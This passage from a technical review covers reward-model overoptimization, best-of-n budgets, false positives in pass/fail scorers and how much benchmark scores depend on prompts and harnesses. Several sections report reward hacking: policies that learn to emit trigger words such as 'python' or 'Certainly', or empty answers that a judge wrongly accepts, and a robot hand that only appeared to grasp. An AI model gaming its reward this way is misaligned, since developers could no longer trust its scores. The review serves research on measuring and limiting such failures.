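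The peak gain rose in line with √(log M). The fits had an R² (the share of variation that the formula accounts for) of 97% to 99% when the gold model labelled without noise, and about 95% to 96% when sampling the labels flipped about a third of them.

These numbers are less decisive than they look. Each fit has ten points and two free constants, so it tests the shape of the curve but not the values the theory predicts. For the smallest proxy with noise-free labels, log M gives an R² of 99.0%, against 99.2% for its square root. The fits are so close because log M only rises from 6.4 to 12.6 between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and over that range its square root is nearly linear in log M. With noise-free labels, statistical tests do favour the square root for the two larger proxies. The experiment clearly rules out gains proportional to M or √M, for which R² was 57% and 80% with the smallest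 proxy.

Aouad and colleagues also changed M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so their smallest dataset covers just two prompts. The effect of more labels is therefore confounded with the effect of more varied ones. However, the gold scores they inspected were visibly skewed, so the formula fitted even where its assumption of normality did not hold. They leave human preferences and actual policy training to future work.

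### Training on preferences without a reward model

Many developers now skip the reward model. In direct preference optimization (DPO), they train the policy directly on the preference pairs, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that overoptimization can still occur without a separate proxy.

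They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using 92,000 preference pairs. They compared DPO with IPO and SLiC, two related methods with different loss functions, and tested each method with seven settings of the constant that limits KL. They measured the win rate as how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset. As KL grew, the win rate rose and then fell for all three methods. Models with loose KL limits typically did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The 1-billion-parameter model's win rate began to fall almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

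Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a parabola in KL. But a parabola in √KL, the general shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The data therefore support a rise and then a fall in win rate, but aren't enough to determine the exact form of the curve. Each win rate comes from 256 prompts, so its standard error is up to 3 percentage points. The judge was GPT-4, an LLM whose verdicts are not a known true score.

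Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to how little the preference pairs constrain the model. Suppose there are three possible answers, and the data contain one vote for the first over the second and one for the reverse. If the first two answers started out equally likely, the DPO loss is lowest whenever the model keeps them equally likely. A model that splits its answers evenly between those two meets that condition, and so does one that almost always gives the third answer, which nobody has judged. Real preference datasets cover a tiny fraction of the possible answers, so training can shift probability towards unjudged text without increasing the loss.

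An obvious warning signal also failed. A DPO-trained model implies a reward for each answer, based on how much more likely training has made that answer. Among models of the same size, Rafailov and colleagues found no relationship between the win rate and how often this reward agrees with the preference labels.

*RePO* (2025) reports the same rise and fall for a newer direct method on models of 8 and 9 billion parameters, again using GPT-4 win rates in place of the true score. It measures optimization pressure as the average margin between the implied rewards of preferred and rejected answers. The type of formula Gao and colleagues used also fits the results under this measure.

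### The same experiment with human labels

The rise and fall first appeared in experiments with human labellers. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) trained a reward model on human comparisons of summaries and optimized policies against it to different degrees. As optimization increased, labellers liked the summaries more at first and then less. Under the heaviest optimization, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences.

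In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) compared human annotators directly with simulated ones. They collected crowdworkers' preferences on 10,000 instructions, trained a reward model on them and used it to optimize a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model by best-of-n, reinforcement learning and a third method that trains on best-of-n outputs. They calculated win rates from separate crowdworker judgments. They then repeated the whole procedure with two kinds of simulated annotator. One was GPT-4 with a single prompt, and the other was a pool of 13 differently prompted annotators, with a quarter of the training labels flipped at random.

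With human labels, the win rate rose and then fell as the proxy score increased. The noisy pool reproduced this pattern, but with the single GPT-4 annotator the win rate did not decline. Under GPT-4's labels, best-of-1,024 also looked much better than reinforcement learning, in sharp contrast to the human results. Yet GPT-4 agreed with the human majority about as often as an individual person did, roughly 65% of the time.

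Dubois and colleagues suspect that consistency explains the difference. Their measure of variation among annotators was 0.35 for people and 0.1 for GPT-4. Inconsistent labels produce a worse reward model, which fails sooner under optimization. Gao and colleagues saw a decline even with perfectly consistent labels, so label noise is not necessary for one. But an evaluator who measures a failure budget with a clean gold model and then trains the real scorer on human labels should expect the real budget to be smaller.

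### Blind spots shared with the gold model

The main objection to the design is that the gold model can be wrong. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that this "ground truth" is a fixed model standing in for human labels, which weakens any inference to deployed systems. In the riddle example, the gold model gave 0.55 to the pothole answer, which the proxy picked with 30,000 draws, and only 0.48 to the correct answer, "A sponge".

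Errors that only the gold model makes will tend to average out over many prompts, unlike errors it shares with its proxies. If the gold model and a proxy both overrate long answers, selection will favour length, and both scores will go up while the answers get no better. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that reward models may be substantially correlated, and theirs all came from the GPT-3 family.

Suppose the best-of-n curve has α = 1 and β = 0.2, but a flaw common to both models supplies a fifth of the initial gain, so the real α is 0.8. The true peak is then at 4 nats (about 150 draws) instead of 6.25 nats (about 1,400 draws), and the experiment would have overstated the safe number of draws almost tenfold.

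One reply is to make the gold model as different from the proxies as possible. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that researchers usually choose a gold model much larger than the proxies because the human preferences it stands in for are too complex for a proxy to capture. Gao and colleagues' largest proxy was half the size of their gold model. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model at least 17 times larger than their proxies and from a different company. Models from different companies can still share errors, for example if their training data came from people with the same tastes.

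Anthropic used a variant that is more vulnerable to the objection. As Lambert describes it, Anthropic split its preference data in half, trained a 52-billion-parameter model on each half, optimized a policy against the first model and scored the policy with both. Any gap between the two scores shows that the policy exploited quirks of one half of the data. The comparison can't detect the effect of a preference present throughout the dataset, because it raises both scores equally.

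The human experiments are a better answer, because Stiennon and Dubois and their colleagues found the same rise and fall without a gold model. These results support the shape of the curve but don't confirm the location of the peak measured with a particular gold model. Shared flaws and unusually clean labels both tend to make that peak appear too late, so an evaluator should treat a budget from a gold-model experiment as more likely to be too generous than too strict.

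Human labelers have blind spots too. Dubois and colleagues noticed that their crowdworkers preferred longer answers, and best-of-16 roughly doubled the average length, from 278 characters to 570. The same pool of workers supplied the training labels and the final judgments, so we can't tell from the win rates whether the answers improved or just got longer. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball when it wasn't. More labels from people watching the same camera view would have repeated the mistake.

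## Estimating the optimization budget at which a metric fails

A gold model can supply millions of true scores, but the budget estimated from them is likely to be too high for the scorer an evaluator uses in practice. The evaluator can instead measure that scorer's budget directly, using labels from people or another trusted source. These labels are expensive, and there may be only a few hundred, so it matters a lot which answers are labeled.

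### One pool of answers

For best-of-n, an evaluator can proceed as follows:

1. Choose the measure of pressure (here n) and the largest value worth testing.
2. For each of a set of prompts, draw one pool of N answers, with N several times the largest n.
3. Score every answer with the proxy and sort each pool by that score.
4. Have the trusted source label a sample of the answers without seeing their proxy scores.
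5. Estimate the average true score at each n.
6. Put an interval on the peak and set the working budget below it.

There is no need to draw fresh answers for each n. Any n answers from the pool make a fair best-of-n trial, and we can average over all such trials at once. Number the answers from 1 (lowest proxy score) to N (highest). Answer i wins a trial if the other n − 1 answers all come from the i − 1 below it. This happens in C(i − 1, n − 1) of the C(N, n) possible trials, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If yᵢ is the true score of answer i, the estimate is

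true score at n = Σ yᵢ × C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

Take a pool of four answers whose true scores, in proxy order, are 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1:

| n | Weights on the four answers | Estimated true score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.425 |
| 2 | 0, 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 | 0.433 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 1/4, 3/4 | 0.300 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.100 |

The peak is at n = 2, but its lead over n = 1 is far too small to trust in a pool of four answers. At n = 4 the estimate depends entirely on one answer, so N should be several times the largest n.

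### Which answers to label

Labels are most useful on the answers with the largest weights. At n = 100, the top 1% of the pool carries about 63% of the weight, so most labels on randomly chosen answers add little to the estimate. In general, m random labels are about as informative as 2m/n labels on the answers that best-of-n would select. For 500 random labels and n = 100, that is about ten labels.

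Dividing each pool into bands that halve in size towards the top works much better. With 1,024 answers per prompt, the bottom band holds 512 answers, the next 256, and so on, up to two bands of two answers each. Labelling one random answer from each of the ten bands on 50 prompts takes 500 labels. In the formula, the evaluator multiplies each labelled answer's weight by the number of answers in its band. At n = 100, these labels have an effective sample size of about 250. If half the selected answers are right, the standard error is roughly 3 percentage points, compared with 16 for random labelling without bands.

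That calculation leaves out differences between prompts. If accuracy varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 30 points, using only 50 prompts adds an error of about 4 points, and labelling more answers to the same prompts won't reduce it.

Another scheme needs no weights. The evaluator shuffles a prompt's answers, goes through them in order, and labels each one whose proxy score beats all the earlier ones. These are the winners at every n from 1 to N, and a pool of 1,024 has about 7.5 of them on average. The curve is noisier because each prompt contributes a single trial at each n.

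### From a peak to a working budget

An evaluator can bootstrap an interval for the peak's location by resampling the prompts with replacement, recomputing the curve and recording where it peaks, about a thousand times. The middle 95% of those peak locations is the interval. It will often be very wide because the curve is flat near the top. On the example best-of-n curve with α = 1 and β = 0.2, any n between about 120 and 31,000 gives at least 95% of the peak gain.

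Because the curve is flat near its peak, setting the budget at the low end of the interval usually gives up little quality and avoids the range where the true score may be falling. If most of the resampled curves are still rising at the largest n tested, the evaluator has found only a lower bound on the budget at which the true score peaks. If a curve has several turning points, the evaluator needs to show a plot rather than report a single number.

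Picking the highest point of a noisy curve also favours points that noise has pushed up, so the evaluator should check the chosen budget on new prompts. This check takes two labels per prompt, one for a random answer and one for the best-of-n winner.

A measured budget applies only to the model, scorer and kind of prompt used to measure it. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of scorer errors, cites a scorer working without reference answers that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. A budget measured on an older model may therefore be far too large for a newer, stronger one.

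### HedgeTune

HedgeTune, the slope-based algorithm from Khalaf and colleagues, takes a set of answers with both proxy and true scores. For best-of-n, it first replaces each proxy score with its percentile u. For a trial value of n, it then estimates the slope of the true-score curve:

slope = Σ r(u) × (1/n + log u) × n·uⁿ⁻¹ × Δu

where r(u) is the true score and Δu is the spacing between percentiles. A standard root-finding method, such as bisection, adjusts n until the slope is zero, and the algorithm rounds the result to a whole number.

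The factor (1/n + log u) is positive for answers above the percentile e^(−1/n) and negative for those below it. This boundary is near the 90th percentile at n = 10 and the 99th at n = 100. Raising n makes answers above the boundary more likely to be selected and the rest less likely, so the true score peaks when the effects of these two changes cancel.

Khalaf and colleagues first tried a case they could solve exactly, in which the true score is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), where u is an answer's percentile on the proxy metric. The true score rises until about the 92nd percentile, then falls to zero at the 100th. If n answers are drawn and the one with the highest proxy score is kept, the expected true score is proportional to n/((n + 12)(n + 13)). This peaks at n = √156, or about 12.5, and HedgeTune correctly found that threshold. On a scale where the best possible answer gets 1, the expected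 true score is 0.19 with one draw, 0.68 with 12 or 13, and 0.32 with 80.

The synthetic experiment with the reversed top slice used 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post, and HedgeTune again located the peak. The third experiment used a gold model trained on human preferences. Small proxy models were trained on 10,000 to 80,000 of the gold model's comparisons, and for some proxies a quarter of the labels were wrong. Each proxy scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Where the true score rose and then fell, the researchers could find a threshold that maximized it.

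These experiments had 60,000 true scores for one prompt, then about 10 million, far more than people could supply. Khalaf and colleagues suggest using an LLM judge or an expensive reward model for a one-time calibration, which brings back the problem of shared blind spots. The number of human labels needed depends on n. By the calculation above, a standard error of 5 points at n = 100 requires about 5,000 random labels or 200 banded ones. Finding where the slope reaches zero requires more, because the slope is small near the peak.

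When labels are few, their spacing and the error in the sum both matter. The published algorithm treats the labelled answers as evenly spaced, so an evaluator who labels mostly near the top must take percentiles from the whole pool and use the width of each label's band in the sum. The sum is still an approximation. On the four-answer pool, with percentiles of 25, 50, 75 and 100, the slope reaches zero at about n = 3, but the exact averages peak at n = 2.

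### Scorers that only pass or fail

A test suite cannot rank the answers that pass, so people usually keep sampling until it accepts one. Suppose a model's answer to some problem is right with probability c, and the scorer accepts every right answer and a fraction f of the wrong ones. A draw is then both right and accepted with probability c, and both wrong and accepted with probability (1 − c)f. The share of accepted answers that are right is

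c / (c + (1 − c)f)

With a false-positive rate f of 2%, this share is 72% when c is 5% but only about 5% when c is 0.1%. The formula does not include the number of attempts, so a larger budget makes the scorer more likely to accept an answer but does not make the accepted answer more likely to be right. If the scorer also rejects a fraction g of right answers, c becomes c(1 − g) in both places. Rejecting 40% of right answers lowers the share from 72% to 61%.

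This ceiling was the main result of *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024), first circulated as "Inference Scaling fLaws". The paper used the original tests of two coding benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, as the scorer and much larger test suites as the ground truth. Weaker models wrote more wrong programs that passed the original tests, so some models could not match one attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited resampling. Those models are now old, but the ceiling follows from the formula and applies to any model that resamples against a scorer with false positives.

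Resampling until an answer is accepted never lowers the number of problems solved, because the process stops at the first accepted answer. It can still reduce the net gain if wrong answers carry a penalty. Suppose half of a benchmark's problems have c = 50%, the other half have c = 0.1%, and f is 2%. With one attempt, 94% of accepted answers are right. With up to 100 attempts, only 54% are, since most of the later acceptances are wrong answers to hard problems. If the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one, the best limit is five attempts, with a net gain of 0.42 per problem, compared with 0.08 at 100 attempts.

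Stroebl and colleagues found similar numbers. When the penalty for a wrong answer was four times the reward for a right one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they tested. With higher penalties, it could be zero. In some model families, however, false positives built up much more slowly, which allowed far more attempts when the penalty was low. The researchers couldn't explain the difference.

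### When training uses the same scorer

Developers also use pass/fail scorers to train models, where false positives have a different effect. If the scorer's false-positive rate is f and its false-negative rate is g, a right answer earns a reward with probability 1 − g and a wrong one with probability f. The difference, J = 1 − f − g, measures how much more likely a right answer is to be rewarded. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models training with random scorer errors and finds that accuracy improves when J is positive, stays the same when J is zero and collapses when J is negative. When J is positive, errors mostly slow learning. A 2% false-positive rate, which ruins resampling on very hard problems, leaves J at 0.98 if there are no false negatives.

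Experiments with random errors partly support this. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on programming problems and corrupted the rewards for groups of answers. The average validation reward stayed within 1 percentage point of the clean run at noise rates up to 20%, and within about 2 points at 30%. They caution that their confidence intervals allow larger losses and that they have not established a general threshold. In work by Lv and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi review, one model scored 72% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards for 40% of the questions flipped, compared with 76% without noise. Another model collapsed when 30% were flipped, although J is still 0.4 at that rate.

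Developers can correct for random errors if they know the error rate. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) uses a small language model to re-examine answers that a rule-based checker rejected. It estimates from the results how often the checker rejects correct answers, and adjusts the training signal accordingly.

The outcome is very different when the model can learn to trigger the error. In experiments by Egashira and colleagues, which Gupta and Joshi also review, a scorer that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python" reduced accuracy on arithmetic from 85.6% to 0.6%. Accuracy was 64.3% when the scorer instead wrongly accepted answers opening with "Certainly". The damage depended on how much extra reward the trigger earned and how often the model produced it before training. When a trigger worked only half the time, the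 model did not learn to exploit it.

A scorer's error rate on a fixed set of answers therefore gives little idea of how much training it can withstand before it fails. The equivalent of the best-of-n sweep is to save checkpoints during training, sample answers from each, and compare the training reward with trusted labels. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) did this for scorers of mathematical answers, using 1,000 training questions per checkpoint and trusted labels from GPT-4o. One scorer, a small language model fine-tuned for the job, did well on static tests. But after about 450 training iterations, its reward diverged sharply from GPT-4o's, and training eventually collapsed. The same small model without fine-tuning did not fail this way.

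*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checked medical and science answers against a panel of reference judges every 25 training iterations. It compared a cheap scorer, which agreed with the panel 76–82% of the time, and an expensive one, which agreed 92% of the time. The expensive scorer reduced exploitation, but throughout training the panel still rejected a non-trivial share of the criteria that scorer had newly credited.

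One run is not enough to set a training budget. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Li and colleagues in which ten runs against the same LLM judge differed only in their random seed. Five runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted, and this behavior was established within about 170 steps. An evaluator who had seen only one of the other five runs might have concluded that the judge was safe.

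### Whether a static benchmark can replace the sweep

A sweep takes a lot of compute, but an ordinary reward-model benchmark may not be a reliable substitute. These benchmarks measure how often a reward model prefers the better of two answers. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between this accuracy and the performance of the policy optimized against the reward model. Reward models with similar accuracy could behave quite differently under optimization, as we would expect from the theory.

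Better-designed benchmarks come closer to predicting overoptimization. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) ran best-of-n with up to 1,024 draws on 500 mathematics problems for each of 14 reward models, which took over 500,000 inferences per reward model. They fitted Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve to both the proxy and the true score, and defined the degree of overoptimization as the area between the two curves divided by the area under the true one. They then tried to predict this ratio with 16 benchmark designs.

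A design like RewardBench's, which compared one human solution with one GPT-4 answer per problem, had an r² of only 0.03. Human solutions were about half as long as machine-written ones, and reward models could use such differences to tell the answers apart without judging the mathematics. The best design had an r² of 0.94. It compared three right answers with three wrong ones, all from a variety of models, and counted a success only if every right answer outscored every wrong one. Rewriting the same answer in several styles worked much less well.

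This is good evidence on how to build a benchmark, but the sweep is still necessary. The degree of overoptimization is an area, and two reward models with the same area can peak at different values of n. It also comes from a best-of-n sweep, so it may not carry over to training. Kim and colleagues found that the designs that best predicted overoptimization were not the best at predicting results after reinforcement learning, which they relate to Goodhart's law. One design with an r² near 0.9 for overoptimization had an r² of 0.74 for reinforcement learning, while another had over 0.83 for reinforcement learning. But with only 14 reward models, the 95% intervals for those last two values run from roughly 0.37 to 0.91 and from 0.54 to 0.94, so the difference could easily be chance. Picking the best of 16 designs on the same 14 models also inflates the chosen design's r².

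In tests on code and safety with nine reward models, the approach beat the existing benchmarks in both areas, but r² on safety was not statistically significant. A static benchmark like this is useful for discarding reward models that score poorly before running a sweep on the rest.

### Methods that move the peak

Several methods let a developer optimize a proxy score further before the true score falls. The simplest is soft selection, which draws one of the n candidates at random with probability proportional to e^(λ × proxy score). At λ = 0 every candidate is equally likely, and as λ grows the method approaches best-of-n. With two candidates one point apart and λ = 2, the higher-scoring one is chosen 88% of the time. If λ is moderate, an answer whose proxy score is far too high is not chosen automatically.

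When Khalaf and colleagues reversed only the top 5% of proxy scores in an experiment with 60,000 summaries, well-tuned soft selection beat best-of-n by about 10% from around 50 draws onwards. But tuning λ requires true scores, as tuning n does. They acknowledge that their single-peak guarantee does not cover soft selection and that HedgeTune can become numerically unstable with it. They offer a variant, best-of-Poisson, which picks the number of draws at random and has only one setting to tune.

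Pessimism lowers the score of answers where the reward model is likely to be unreliable. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. The network predicts badly on unusual answers, so they subtract a constant multiple of its error from the reward. They test this with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and up to 512 draws, training the network only on problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The table gives accuracy at the best n, then at n = 512.

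| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty greatly reduced the decline, but Yu and colleagues overstate this when they describe accuracy as improving consistently with more draws. Outside GSM8K, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical answer worked best. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, the reward model did so much harm at 512 draws that the penalty only partly offset it. The penalty also doesn't protect against wrong answers that look typical, and its weight needs tuning. On GSM8K, raising the weight from 0.2 to 0.8 increased accuracy at 512 draws from 72.5% to 81.0%.

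Another way to detect unreliable scores is to train several reward models and distrust answers on which they disagree. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a survey, describes such ensembles as a common way to estimate a reward model's uncertainty. A developer can average the scores, take the lowest, or subtract a penalty for disagreement. All of these fail on errors that the models share, because the models then agree. Gupta and Joshi cite a measurement in which nine leading LLM judges together provided only about as much information as two independent judges would. By the usual formula, this implies a correlation of about 0.44 between any two judges' errors.

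The most direct test of soft selection outside language tasks comes from robotics. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a robot-control model propose up to 75 short action sequences at a time in a simulated environment. A second simulator predicted each sequence's outcome and picked the best. The researchers introduced errors into this second simulator by adding 10 cm of noise to object positions, or by making the arm respond too weakly or too strongly.

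Over all 60 cases, more candidates still helped slightly. The robot completed the task safely in 43.8% of episodes with one candidate and 47.0% with 75, compared with 49.8% when the simulator had no errors. Safe completion declined in particular groups, such as one set of tasks around simulated human hands, where it fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75. Each group is weak evidence on its own, because Khattar and colleagues chose these groups for showing the effect and each has 50 episodes or fewer. Replaying the same saved decisions with different numbers of candidates gave stronger evidence. The number of times the robot chose an unsafe action that the simulator had predicted to be safe rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75.

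With 75 candidates, the best soft-selection setting raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% when the simulated arm was too weak, from 47.8% to 52.2% when it was too strong, and from 44.5% to 45.8% with noisy positions. These gains are modest, and each is the best of four settings tried. Each percentage comes from 600 episodes, so even the larger gains are only about one and a half standard errors if the episodes are independent. No single setting was best for both safety and completion under every type of error. Changing the relative weight of safety and task progress helped in some cases and made others worse. Adopting any of these methods changes the selection rule, so a developer needs to repeat the sweep with the new rule to find its peak.

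## How much scores and rankings change with the test setup

Even when nobody optimizes against it, a benchmark score depends on choices the benchmark leaves open, such as the wording of the prompt, the labels and order of the options, and how a program extracts the model's answer from its output. A developer can also try 26 setups and publish the highest score, which is best-of-26 selection applied to setups instead of answers.

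### Factorial designs and sensitivity indices

To measure the effect of these choices, an evaluator can use a factorial design, which means listing the choices a competent colleague could defend (the factors), listing the settings for each, and running every combination. Three prompts, four option orders and two scoring methods make 24 runs. Changing one factor at a time from a single starting point would take only seven runs, but it would miss interactions, in which the effect of one choice depends on another.

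Suppose an evaluator tests one model with two prompts and two scoring methods. In generation scoring, the model writes an answer and a program reads it. In likelihood scoring, the evaluator computes the probability the model assigns to each option and counts the most probable one as the model's answer.

| | Prompt A | Prompt B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 80 | 76 | 78 |
| Likelihood | 50 | 54 | 52 |
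| Average | 65 | 65 | 65 |

The four scores lie 15, 11, 15 and 11 points from the overall average, so their variance is (225 + 121 + 225 + 121)/4 = 173. A factor's first-order index is the share of this variance that comes from the factor's own averages:

first-order index = Var(average score at each setting of the factor) / Var(score)

The two scoring methods' averages are each 13 points from 65, so the index for scoring method is 169/173, or 0.98. Both prompts average 65, so the index for the prompt is 0. The remaining 4/173 is the interaction between scoring method and prompt, because prompt B lowers the score under generation and raises it under likelihood.

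The total index adds a factor's interactions to its own effect:

total index = average of Var(score with all other factors fixed) / Var(score)

Within each scoring method, the two prompts' scores are each 2 points from their average. The variance is therefore 4, so the prompt's total index is 4/173, or about 0.02.

Changing the prompt moves every score by 4 points, but both indices make it look unimportant. The first-order index is zero because the loss under one scoring method cancels the gain under the other, and the total index is small because the scoring method has such a large effect. If the evaluator dropped likelihood scoring from the list, the prompt would explain all the variance. Since the indices depend on which options the evaluator lists, a report should also give the effects in points.

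An evaluator who cares about rankings should analyse the difference between the two models' scores. If a rival model scores 78 under generation scoring with either prompt, the first model leads by 2 points with prompt A and trails by 2 with prompt B. The prompt therefore determines which model ranks higher, even though its first-order index is 0.

### The fragility grid

Parupudi (2026), in *There Is No Neutral Harness*, ran a grid of this kind on 12 open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered the same 3,679 four-option questions from ARC, HellaSwag, MMLU and TruthfulQA under 26 configurations. Twenty-four configurations used generation scoring and combined each of four prompt templates with each of six option orders. The other two used likelihood scoring with slightly different prompts. The temperature was zero throughout, to keep random sampling from causing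 differences.

In the reference configuration, which had plain letter labels and the original option order, gemma4-31b came first with 88%. Its score ranged from 31% to 89% across the grid. Four models came first in at least one configuration: gemma4-31b in 16, qwen3-14b in eight, and llama3.3-70b and mixtral-8x7b, which was 11th in the reference ranking, in one each. The Kendall correlation between the reference ranking and the others averaged 0.42 (1 means the same order and −1 the reverse), so changing the configuration reversed the order of about 29% of model pairs on average.

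Parupudi also calls an answer robust if it is correct under all 26 configurations. By that standard, gemma4-31b's accuracy is only 4%. On questions that two models adjacent in the ranking each answered consistently, whether right or wrong, their scores differed by at most one question. Parupudi concludes that these stable questions do not support the order of adjacent models.

This reading is too strong, because the definition itself lowers robust accuracy. If a model has an independent 95% chance of answering a question correctly in each of the 26 configurations, it has only a 26% chance of answering correctly in all of them. Robust accuracy also can't exceed the model's lowest score in any configuration. For gemma4-31b, that score is 31%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

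Similar arithmetic explains the ties. A stable question can separate two models only if one is right in all 26 configurations and the other is wrong in all 26. Suppose one model answers a question correctly 95% of the time, while the other guesses among four options. The chance that the question separates them is 0.95²⁶ × 0.75²⁶, or about 0.00015. Even with a thousand such questions, we would expect the two models to tie on the stable ones. Real models repeat their mistakes more than a random guesser would, so the chance is higher in practice, but the test still has little power to detect a real difference. Parupudi's published records make it possible to measure how little by running the test on the best and worst models in the grid.

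The likelihood configurations change the scoring method and also leave the answer options out of the prompt, which matters a great deal for a question that begins "Which of the following". Parupudi names scoring as the most damaging factor because on average only 31% of questions stay correct when it changes, compared with 40% for the prompt template and 60% for option order. But the 31% figure combines the effect of the scoring method with the effect of hiding the options.

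We can work out from the published results roughly what remains without those two configurations.

| | All 26 configurations | The 24 with generation scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Models that come first somewhere | 4 | 2 |
| Range for gemma4-31b | 31% to 89% | at most 52% to 89% |
| Average correlation with the reference ranking | 0.42 | at most 0.47 |
| Average robust accuracy | 11% | between 11% and 39% |

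The 52% is the runner-up's score in a configuration where gemma4-31b did not make the top two. No configuration had a correlation below −0.09, so removing two of them cannot raise the average much, and the limit on the correlation holds. The upper limit on robust accuracy comes from the questions still answered correctly when only the template or only the option order changes.

The two models that drop out had won by one question and by three. The two that remain are qwen3-14b, which led by at least 91 questions under every option order with digit labels, and gemma4-31b, which led by at least 158 with plain letters. Most of the instability in the rankings therefore comes from the generation configurations.

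Among the three templates with letter labels, the choice of template affects the score far more than the order of the options. gemma4-31b averaged 88%, 82% and 75% across the three. In these 18 runs, the first-order index of the template is about 0.995, and the total index of option order is about 0.005. Option order can still change the ranking. Under the template where gemma4-31b averaged 75%, its score is so close to qwen3-14b's that option order decides which comes first. Reordering also changes many individual answers. With plain letters, gemma4-31b scored between 87% and 89% in each of the six orders because gains and losses on individual questions largely offset each other, but it answered only 80% of the questions correctly in all six.

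Scores dropped most with digit labels, but the cause may be how the test asked for and read answers rather than the labels themselves. The plain-letter template ends by asking for "the letter only", while the digit template ends with "Answer (1-4)". The harness stopped each answer after eight tokens (words or pieces of words) and marked it wrong if it found no number, so a model that began with a full sentence could be cut off before giving its number. If gemma4-31b was right 88% of the time when the harness could read its answer, about 40% of its answers would have to be unreadable to explain a score of 52%. Parupudi recorded how often answers were unreadable but left the analysis for later. The harness can also misread letters. It converts the output to capitals and looks for a standalone A, B, C or D, so the word "a" can count as choosing option A.

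### Crude answer matching as an explanation

Sclar and colleagues reported in 2023 that changing only the formatting could move accuracy by up to 76 points on some tasks, and later work usually treated this sensitivity as a weakness of the models. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity comes from crude scoring.

They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. Where a conventional scorer existed, they compared it with an LLM judge that saw the question, the correct answer and the model's reply. On ARC-Challenge, a science benchmark, Gemma-2-9B scored anywhere from 25% to 90% under conventional scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points across templates. Under the judge, the standard deviation was about 0.5 points. (The paper gives the range under the judge as 17 points, but 12 scores with that standard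 deviation cannot be so far apart, so 1.7 is more likely.)

The rankings also became more stable. The table gives the average Spearman correlation between the rankings that different templates produced.

| Benchmark | Conventional scoring | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 |

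The paper's introduction cites the rise from 0.31 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge, which is the most favourable case. Rankings on GPQA-Diamond still changed substantially under the judge. Every row except MATH compares only four models, so swapping two adjacent models in the ranking is enough to lower the correlation to 0.8.

The conventional method for the three multiple-choice benchmarks was likelihood scoring, so those rows are good evidence that likelihood scores depend on the prompt, but little evidence about programs that read a written answer. The evidence about matching text comes from NarrativeQA, where the conventional scorer counts shared words and gives "Fifty years" only half marks when the reference answer is "50 years". On MATH, a program that recognises equivalent expressions was as stable as the LLM judge, so a well-built parser can give equally stable scores without adding the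 errors that LLM judges make.

Hua and colleagues also had three people label one model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. The labels agreed closely with the judge's verdicts. On 27% of the questions, and 48% of those from GPQA-Diamond, the model was right under some templates and wrong under others. As with option order in Parupudi's grid, many individual answers changed while the average score stayed almost the same.

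### Synonyms, separators and typos

Better scoring cannot correct for rewording that changes the question. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite three benchmarks, either by replacing words with synonyms or by rearranging sentences, and tested 23 models on the rewritten versions. On MMLU, synonyms lowered accuracy by an average of 7.7 points and rearrangement lowered it by 1.6. The researchers conclude that models rely more on surface wording than on abstract linguistic competence.

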